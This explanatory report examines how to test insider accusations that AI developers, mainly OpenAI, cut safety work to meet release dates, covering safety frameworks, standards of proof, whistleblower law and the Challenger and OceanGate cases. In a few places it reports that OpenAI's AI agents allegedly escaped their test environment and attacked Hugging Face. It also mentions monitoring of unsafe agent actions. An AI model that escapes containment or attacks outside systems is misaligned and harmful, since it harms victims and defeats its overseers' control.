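# Insider evidence that AI developers put release dates ahead of known safety problems

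## What the accusation says and what would prove it

Some current and former employees of AI companies accuse their firms of putting release dates ahead of safety. They say that staff knew of a safety problem and that managers cut short or overrode the work meant to deal with it in order to keep a release date. The firms are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of the accusations concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The accusations rest on insider evidence, which here means testimony, documents or interviews from people who work or worked at a firm, including records that the firm published or had to hand over. For example, The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives in 2026 to warn them about weak security,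 and that the executives answered that tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time.

People also make the charge more loosely. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches before he resigned. According to *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), in the Beijing newspaper 新京报, he wrote that the company hurried from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

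Such statements may well be true, but claims about a culture are much harder to check than claims about a decision. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* made this complaint about an earlier group of insiders, who went to the New York Times in 2024. The one specific charge from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that employees may have given so few details because they had signed agreements forbidding them to say more. An investigator can test a claim if it specifies the model, the piece of safety work, the people who made the decision and the date they were trying to meet.

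### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. The developer first trains it to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing, and then trains it further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and new ones can appear unintentionally and unpredictably, as Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The developer therefore has to test the model to find out what it can do. A safety evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to decide whether and how people may use it.

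OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, divides a model's path to release into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During research, the model trains without live internet access. The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the firm before or without public release. Before it starts, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs further safety tests and examines the alerts that internal use produced, and outside parties test its most capable models. A deadline can therefore reduce the time for safety work well before public release.

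Most large developers also publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. The thresholds in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* are tiers of capability. For example, a model in the second tier for cyber offence can automate an attack from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. One in the third tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human help. OpenAI uses proxy evaluations for these abilities and weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as red-teaming (attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave) and third-party tests. It treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better tools may draw out more. A shorter test therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do.

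Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do with the results, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. The group may recommend release, or it may ask for more evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI and Microsoft also had a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), that was meant to review models before release. Because the framework allows leaders to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, an accuser has to show more than the rejection. An investigator also has to judge each decision by the version of the rules in force that day, since the rules change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls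 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Safety frameworks across the industry give managers a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to steps as large as pausing development, and it is often unclear who holds a veto. Such vague promises are hard to break, which also matters legally. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. Promises about testing are often firmer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments on when and how often evaluations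 must happen, and intentions to run them in a way that does not underestimate the model. A shortened test may breach either the commitments or the intentions.

As an additional check, Schuett proposes an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. Unlike outside testers, who look at the model, these auditors would look at how the firm came to shorten a test. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit, so at most firms an investigator can't count on finding an auditor's file.

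### The four elements

The accusation has four elements: the developer knew of the problem, it cut or overrode safety work, the release date was a reason for doing so and, if a pattern is alleged, this happened more than once. To see how these differ, suppose a firm has announced a model for 1 June. Its rules call for a four-week test of whether the model can break into well-defended networks. Training overruns, so the test starts on 24 May. The firm runs it for one week and releases the model on time.

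Staff at this firm know that they have not finished checking whether the model is dangerous, though nobody has found that it is. That is enough for the element of knowledge, because a known safety problem is a hazard or a gap in safety work that identifiable people in the firm had recognised before the decision. A message of 25 May in which the head of testing lists the attacks her team will not have time to try would be good evidence, but a worried memo of 10 June would not, because by then everyone is judging the decision in hindsight.

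A short testing period alone does not prove that the firm cut the test, because the team may have bought more computing power and run the full set of attacks in seven days. The investigator needs to compare the original plan with the log of what the team ran. If the plan lists two hundred attacks and the log shows sixty, the firm cut the test. If the head of testing advised against release and an executive went ahead anyway, that is an override, even if the team completed the test.

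The best evidence that the date was the reason would be a request for three more weeks of testing and a reply refusing it because of the 1 June launch. Evidence that the team stopped early because the model had already crossed the threshold and the firm had switched on its strongest safeguards would count against the accusation, since more testing would then have changed nothing. The training overrun also contributed to the short test, but the firm could have moved the launch, and the accusation is about its choice not to.

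One launch can't establish a pattern, so an accuser who alleges one has to look at the firm's other launches too, including those that were delayed. In its August 2026 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI presents new safeguards as guiding the speed of its work. eWeek reported that the company had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and EconoTimes reported that it later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which needed more time to meet safety standards. These delays are evidence against a claim that release dates always take priority over safety. They are weaker evidence about earlier launches, because the delays all came after the cyberattack of July 2026, which had changed the consequences of another mistake for the company.

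The element of knowledge still needs to be defined more precisely, because "they knew" covers very different situations. Suppose a customer discovers in July that the invented firm's model will attack a hospital's network if the user calls the job a training exercise.

- The flaw may have been unknown. The accusation then fails for this flaw, although the short test may explain why nobody had found it.
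- A tester may have seen it and judged it minor, with a low rating in the log. That can be a bad judgement without being a sacrifice of safety to the schedule.
- Staff may have disputed it, some calling it severe and others a quirk that any competent hospital would block.
- The person who decided may have accepted that it was serious, or that nobody could tell, and set it aside.

Only the last of these fully fits the accusation. But a dispute can become such a case if a manager adopts the milder reading just because 1 June is close.

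### Rival explanations

A firm may cut a test despite a known gap for several innocent or partly innocent reasons, and an investigator has to rule these out before blaming the release date. The most common is that safety teams don't have time to examine every risk, so they have to rank them. If the firm had moved its testers from the network test to a biological-weapons test that looked more urgent, it would have made the cut for safety reasons. An investigator can check this by finding out whether the testers were moved to other safety work. In the invented case they were not, because the launch ended the work.

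Honest disagreement about severity is harder to exclude. OpenAI calls its finding on whether a model has reached a threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and competent people will sometimes differ on such judgements. It helps to know when they took their positions, because a specialist who called the flaw minor in March, with technical reasons, is more convincing than a product manager who came to that view on 30 May.

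Sometimes a warning never reaches the executive who signs the release, because an engineer tells a team leader and the team leader softens it. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from their test environment. An executive can set aside a sign to meet a release date only if somebody noticed it, so a plaintiff who can prove only that the company missed the signs has a case about poor monitoring, not about putting the date ahead of safety.

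An understaffed team would have run a short test whatever the release date. If the same team's tests were just as thin on projects with no deadline, the release date explains little. Understaffing is a weaker defence than it may seem, because the executives who set the date usually set the headcount too.

Some developers also believe that releasing a model is safer, because users find faults that a laboratory would miss. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in 2023, "You have to get it out and test it with people." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark and disagrees, arguing that products should stay in the lab until they are fully tested and safe. OpenAI holds a narrower version of Mehdi's view. It thinks that monitoring after release may deal with harmful manipulation,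 such as influence operations, better than tests beforehand. A related argument is that holding back achieves little once a rival has released something as dangerous. The trade site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise. A firm that sincerely releases in order to learn will normally start with a small group of users, watch them closely and keep a way to withdraw the model. If it did none of this, it probably adopted the belief later to justify the release.

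All of these accounts can be partly true alongside the accusation. An understaffed team may also have had a fixed date.

A trade-off therefore doesn't prove wrongdoing. Every launch goes ahead with known flaws, and the frameworks are written on that assumption. OpenAI releases a model when it considers the risk that remains after safeguards acceptable, and it records why, including the conditions under which the justification might fail. OpenAI's framework covers severe harms, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and many lesser faults therefore never reach that test. One would expect a careful firm to have a list of unsolved problems on launch day. An investigator should worry more if the firm broke its own rule, loosened a threshold after seeing the score, or kept the result from the people whose job was to review it.

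However, outsiders often lack a stated risk limit against which to judge a company's decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an argument from evidence about the risk. Such documents would give an investigator a dated record of what the firm believed and why.

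### Standards of proof

The amount of evidence needed depends on who is judging the claim. Newspapers have no fixed threshold, but editors usually want documents or more than one source, plus a reply from the firm. In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must show that the publisher knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A newspaper can therefore act responsibly in printing a claim that later turns out to be wrong. In the invented case, two employees with matching memories and a copy of the test plan would probably be enough for a newspaper to publish the story.

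An accident inquiry is meant to establish what happened and how to prevent it from happening again. US air-crash investigators, for example, determine a "probable cause", and under international aviation rules, their purpose is not to apportion blame. An inquiry therefore has more freedom than a court in naming causes, and can list schedule pressure as a contributing factor without finding that any one person gave in to it. The presidential commission on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger examined the launch schedule as well as the failed seal.

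In a civil suit, the plaintiff ordinarily has to show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not. Punitive damages in California have a higher standard of proof, which is "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The complaint that opens the Attorney General's case against OpenAI is made on "information and belief", the usual wording for allegations that a plaintiff believes but does not yet claim to know first-hand. The state is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, neither of which requires proof of a motive. So California could win without any court deciding whether a release date was the reason for OpenAI's conduct.

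The standard also gives odd results when a claim has several parts. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer knew of the problem, a 70 per cent chance that it cut safety work, and a 70 per cent chance that the release date was a reason for the cut. If the three were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. They are seldom independent, since a single e-mail may support all three, so the true figure lies somewhere between 34 and 70 per cent. Courts generally assess each part separately, but whether the accusation as a whole is probably true depends on the chance that all three parts hold.

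A criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges generally decline to express as a percentage. The prosecutor also needs a statute that makes the conduct a crime and, for most serious offences, must prove a particular defendant's state of mind. At the invented firm, the head of testing knew about the gap and the chief executive insisted on 1 June. The prosecutor may have no one to charge without proof that her warning reached him.

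## Getting the evidence: sources, legal protection and retaliation

Proof that a warning reached the chief executive must nearly always come from inside the firm. Outsiders can see when a model was released and read the safety report published with it, but the original test plan, the request for more time and the refusal exist only in the firm's records and its staff's memories. An investigator can obtain this evidence through seven main kinds of source, all incomplete.

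### Kinds of source

A named whistleblower can explain how a decision came about, and other people can question her. She chooses what to tell, and she knows only what her job let her see. A tester may remember exactly which attacks her team skipped but have no idea what the board discussed. Her account is usually less reliable on executives' motives than on her own work, though she may sound equally sure of both.

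Anonymous interviews let reporters hear from current employees who could lose their jobs by speaking openly. But the reporter decides whom to call and which remarks to print, and readers can't tell whether a source saw the events firsthand. Several sources may also have heard the story from the same colleague, so an account attributed to "four people familiar with the matter" may come from one person.

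A leaked document shows what somebody wrote on a particular day, before anyone knew the outcome. But the leaker chooses which documents to release, and may leave out a reply that changes their meaning. When Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal research to the Wall Street Journal in 2021, Facebook published annotated copies of two slide decks and complained that the newspaper had ignored the context. The complaint was self-serving, but nobody could dismiss it without seeing the rest of the research.

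Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and submit to questioning, can reach material that employees would not dare to copy. In Musk v. Altman, for instance, it produced sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety reviews. But lawyers request what their legal claims require, so in a contract suit they may never ask for the test logs. The firm can also withhold its communications with its lawyers, and the public sees only what the parties file unsealed. A settlement may end the process before anything becomes public.

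A legislative committee with subpoena power can demand internal documents even if nobody has sued or broken a law. Its members and their staff choose what to publish, and they tend to prefer the most embarrassing lines. The most quoted of the internal Boeing messages that reached Congress in 2020 described the 737 MAX as "designed by clowns". The message is good evidence of an employee's contempt for the project, but it does little to show that Boeing knew of the flight-control fault behind two crashes.

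Accident boards have specialists, legal powers and access to the wreckage. They choose their own lines of inquiry and can question people who never complained. But they start only after an accident, when every witness knows the outcome, and only where a law gives them authority. AI developers in California report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour.

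An inquiry run by the developer itself has the best access but the least independence, because the developer sets the questions and decides how much to publish. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the board's brief removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and published only a summary of the findings. Outside investigators help, as when METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Even then, it matters who set the investigators' terms and what they could not see.

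Weak sources often lead to stronger ones. An anonymous tester who has no proof may know the name of a log that would prove the claim, and a committee or a plaintiff's lawyer can then demand the log.

### Interviews and documents

An interviewer should begin with open questions, because a leading question can change what a witness remembers. In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who heard the verb "smashed" in the question estimated 40.5 miles an hour on average, compared with 34 for those who heard "hit". In a second experiment, 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group remembered, a week later, broken glass that was not in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 in the "hit" group. At the invented firm, "What happened in the last week of May?" is therefore a better opening question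 than "Did the chief executive refuse more time because of the launch?" The interviewer can ask about the launch after writing down the witness's own account.

The interviewer should next find out how the witness knows each thing. Suppose a tester watched the network test stop after sixty attacks. Her manager told her that the chief executive had refused an extension, and she concluded that the launch was the reason. She witnessed the sixty attacks first-hand. Her account of the refusal is hearsay, a report of what somebody else said, and her explanation of it is a guess, perhaps a good one. The interviewer should then speak to the manager. American courts exclude a lot of hearsay, but in a suit against a firm they usually admit what its employee said about her own job while she held it, so the manager's remark could become evidence.

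It is better to interview witnesses separately and ask each one what the firm would say in its defence. An interviewer should also ask about money, pending lawsuits, and how and why the witness left. If the witness has a grievance, readers need to know about it, and the firm will certainly mention it, but it doesn't mean the witness is lying.

The investigator has to establish who created a document and how it travelled from there. The original file is better evidence than a screenshot, which is easy to fake or crop, especially if a second recipient has the same copy of the file. The investigator also has to check that the record is complete. In the invented case, an e-mail of 27 May refusing three more weeks would be misleading if a message of 28 May granted two. The investigator should therefore ask for the whole thread, the attachments and any later version of the plan and, if the document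 is a draft, check whether the author ever sent it.

Before publishing, the investigator should put the specific allegations to the firm and give it enough time to look up the answers. Questions such as why a test stopped on 31 May, who approved stopping it, and where the testers went next are more useful than a request for comment on "safety culture", which will produce a statement that the firm takes safety seriously. If the answers hold up, the investigator may have to drop the story. To protect the source, the investigator can describe a document's contents without sending a copy, since small differences in wording may reveal whose copy it was.

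### OceanGate

The case of the Titan submersible combined several kinds of evidence. David Lochridge was director of marine operations at OceanGate, which planned to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a vessel with a carbon-fibre hull. In January 2018 he inspected the vessel and gave managers a written report. In the report and in later court filings, he objected that nobody had scanned the hull for flaws and that the viewport's maker would certify it only to 1,300 metres, while the wreck lies at about 3,800 metres. OceanGate dismissed him within days of the report.

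Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that handles many whistleblower cases. OceanGate sued him. It said he was not an engineer, had refused to accept the lead engineer's assurances and had given confidential information to outsiders. He countersued for wrongful dismissal. They settled in November 2018, and Lochridge dropped his complaint. In June 2023 the Titan imploded, killing all five people aboard.

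An outsider reading the court papers in 2018 could hardly have known whom to believe. The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation later had sworn testimony, company records and the wreckage. In its August 2025 report, the board blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and concluded that the deaths were preventable. It also found that managers had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. The board called OSHA's slow handling of Lochridge's complaint a missed opportunity, because stepping in early might have made OceanGate comply with the rules or give up its Titanic dives.

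But Lochridge had inspected OceanGate's first hull. The company found a crack in it after he left, and the hull that failed was its replacement. His report is strong evidence that the company knew in 2018 that diving with an unscanned carbon-fibre hull was dangerous. The board had to use later evidence to assess the second hull, including sensor data recorded after a loud bang on a dive in 2022. Lochridge also testified that the whole idea behind the company was to make money, but this was his opinion, unlike his first-hand account of the inspection.

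### What has kept AI staff silent

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company or reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. After Vox reported the terms, Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then told former employees that it would not do so, and released them from the promise unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. A former employee's silence before May 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they had no concerns. Staff who left later could criticise the company more freely, but they still had to keep its information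 confidential.

In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of the thirteen withheld their names. The group asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. According to Platformer, OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. The company also created an anonymous hotline.

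The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts wrote in 2025 at the governor's request, describes the same gap. A developer that releases a model without following its own safety policy may create an obvious risk but break no law, and an employee who reports it may have no protection.

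Employees have other reasons to stay quiet. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), foreign staff may lose their visa along with their job, and courts disagree about what happens to unvested equity after a retaliatory dismissal. What happens to colleagues also affects whether employees speak up. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Even so, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier in 2026.

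### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes the gap by letting the state fine large frontier developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started such a training run, and it is large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large.

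Any employee of a developer in California can report a violation of SB 53 to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The state's older whistleblower law forbids the firm to retaliate if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report. SB 53 also lets some staff, called covered employees, report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if the firm has broken no law, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025). These reports must go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee who can investigate.

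This extra right belongs to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk". Under the definition FindLaw reproduces, the risk must be foreseeable, and a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. LawAI notes that the definition excludes cyberattacks that a human directs with the model's help, however large.

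If the invented firm counts as large and its published framework required the four-week test, its head of testing has a good case for protection. She can tell the Attorney General that the firm skipped most of the test, without estimating how many people might die. If the four weeks appeared only in an internal plan, she would probably have to show reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk existed, which is hard when the firm didn't finish the testing. Neither protection covers taking the story to a newspaper.

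If she sues, she first has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The firm must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

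SB 53 still doesn't cover some of the best-placed witnesses, including contractors, who often attack and test models before release, and the staff of outside evaluators. Early drafts were broader, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The state can fine a firm only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although an employee's own lawsuit could cost the firm far more. Journalists can't obtain the reports through a public records request because the California Legislature exempted them.

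The European Union's rules protect more kinds of people. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The Directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed and people who work for contractors and suppliers, if they learned of the breach through their work. Unlike SB 53, it also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report inside the firm or to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has had a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. They can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time, or straight away if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public, that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation,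 or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach.

The report must still concern a breach of the law, though the AI Act makes a breach easier to show. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, so a drastically shortened test might count as a breach. But the protection works through the employment laws of member states, so an engineer with a Californian contract probably could not use it to contest a dismissal in San Francisco.

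The United States has no comparable federal law unless Congress has acted very recently. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups later urged the committee's chairman to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August Sayidali and her co-authors still described both as proposals. In the same month, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which is selective, listed only the TAKE IT DOWN Act under enacted laws. Anyone advising a source should check whether the final defence act includes the amendment.

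The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation of federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a superior, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. A worker who won a retaliation case could get her job back with double back pay, and workers could not sign these rights away in a contract. But the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that a company could point to almost any response as a defence. The bill also omits violations of state law, including SB 53, and would not cover evaluators at independent organisations like METR.

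### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety group, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

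A week later, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking material for an article in The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor, and say the article damaged their work. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. They write that the company was still working out its policies at the time, and Korbak says he tried to follow those policies as they stood. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

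The central issue in Wang's case is her access to an executive's e-mail account. She says she had permission to use the account for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed an investigation that found violations of clear policies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company gave no specifics. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. The company did not connect the dismissals with METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not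 in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Korbak accepts that he talked to METR, Balesni that he shared material outside the company, and Wang that she opened the e-mail. They and OpenAI disagree about whether the rules allowed these actions and why the company reacted as it did. Even if the three broke the rules, OpenAI could have punished them more harshly because of their views. It may also have good reasons for giving few details, since employers often avoid discussing personnel matters in public.

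SB 53 might not help the three dismissed employees much. As safety staff they probably count as covered employees, but the law does not protect disclosures to METR. They would have a stronger case if they had reported a qualifying danger or violation to a superior and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal, but they do not claim this in their letter. They also do not accuse OpenAI there of cutting a test to keep a launch date, so the dismissals are not direct evidence that the company put release dates ahead of known safety problems. The dismissals may reduce how much evidence comes out later, because the three say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

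The public record doesn't show what METR and the other companies received, which written policies applied at the time, or whether OpenAI has kept employees who did similar things. Korbak's messages to METR would settle part of this, and METR should have its own copies. Balesni's account depends on what he sent to his managers for checking. In Wang's case, the IT request and her message to the executive should both have dates.

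## Showing what a firm knew, and when

Dated messages are also the best evidence of what a firm knew about a hazard. Investigators usually put every relevant e-mail, test report and meeting record in date order. For each one, they note who wrote it, who received it, how serious those people thought the problem was at the time, and what those people had the power to do about it.

A name on a distribution list doesn't prove that the person read the message, though a reply does. The severity rating should be the one the firm gave at the time, on the scale it used then, because people tend to remember their doubts as stronger once something has gone wrong. The investigator should include the reassuring documents too, since a list of only warnings would make any firm look reckless.

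At the invented firm, suppose the head of testing writes to a product manager on 25 May that her team will not have time for most of its attacks. On 26 May the product manager tells the chief executive that testing is "on track, with some items open". Both of them know about the gap, but neither can move the launch. The chief executive, who can, has read only the reassuring version. The firm's files contain a clear warning, but no evidence that the person who insisted on the 1 June launch had seen it.

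American courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let a jury combine what different employees knew. Other courts have refused to establish a guilty state of mind this way. To show that a firm put a date ahead of safety, an accuser needs to identify someone who could have moved the date and who either knew about the hazard or deliberately avoided learning about it.

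### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and the second was meant to hold if the first failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, collected the records of both organisations. Its report contains enough detail to build a timeline of the warnings.

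| Date | Who told whom | How serious they thought it was | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1978 and January 1979 | John Miller, a branch chief at Marshall, to his superior | Proper sealing was "mandatory" to prevent "catastrophic failure" | The Commission found no reply |
| December 1982 | Marshall, in its list of critical parts | The second ring might not seal, so a leak past the first could destroy the shuttle | Senior NASA officials waived the rule requiring a backup |
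| February 1985 | Thiokol to Marshall | Cold made leaks past the first ring more likely, but the condition was "acceptable" | NASA headquarters received a one-page chart that did not mention temperature |
| July 1985 | Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, in the problem log | Serious enough for a "launch constraint", after a first ring failed to seal | He waived the constraint for six flights in a row |
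| 31 July 1985 | Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering | NASA could lose a flight and its crew | Thiokol set up a team in August |
| 9 August 1985 | Thiokol to Marshall | In a test at 50°F (10°C), a ring had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes | Ten days later the two organisations told headquarters that it was safe to keep flying |
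| 1 October 1985 | Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, to Allan McDonald, who ran the project there | "HELP!" Colleagues were delaying the team's work | In December McDonald asked Marshall to close the problem in its log |

The last entry shows that an investigator can't assume a log is accurate. Marshall's log recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, although McDonald had admitted in his letter that a full solution was some time away. Asked why Thiokol wanted to close a problem it was still trying to fix, the engineer Brian Russell testified, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy later called the log entry an error.

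The *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985) is the most famous document in the case. Boisjoly wrote that Thiokol had been flying "without fear of failure" while it looked for a better design. That position had changed because, on a flight in April, the first ring in a joint had failed to seal and gas had eroded the second. If the same thing happened in a joint between the booster's main segments, he warned, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life".

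The memo proves that Lund had received a grave warning six months before the accident, but not that NASA had. In his account at the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that his boss stamped it "COMPANY PRIVATE" and that very few people saw it until he read it to the Commission. McDonald was one of those few, because Boisjoly had sent him a copy. The memo also doesn't mention cold weather. The February analysis and the August test results are the evidence that both organisations knew about the cold.

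On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. The O-rings had never flown below 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had leaked past rings in both boosters. The engineers had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts. In a teleconference that evening, Lund recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Somebody objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. The managers left the undamaged flights out of the comparison. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said Thiokol's position appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not justify a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch. He later accepted that he might have said such a limit could delay the launch until April.

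Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, then said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready".

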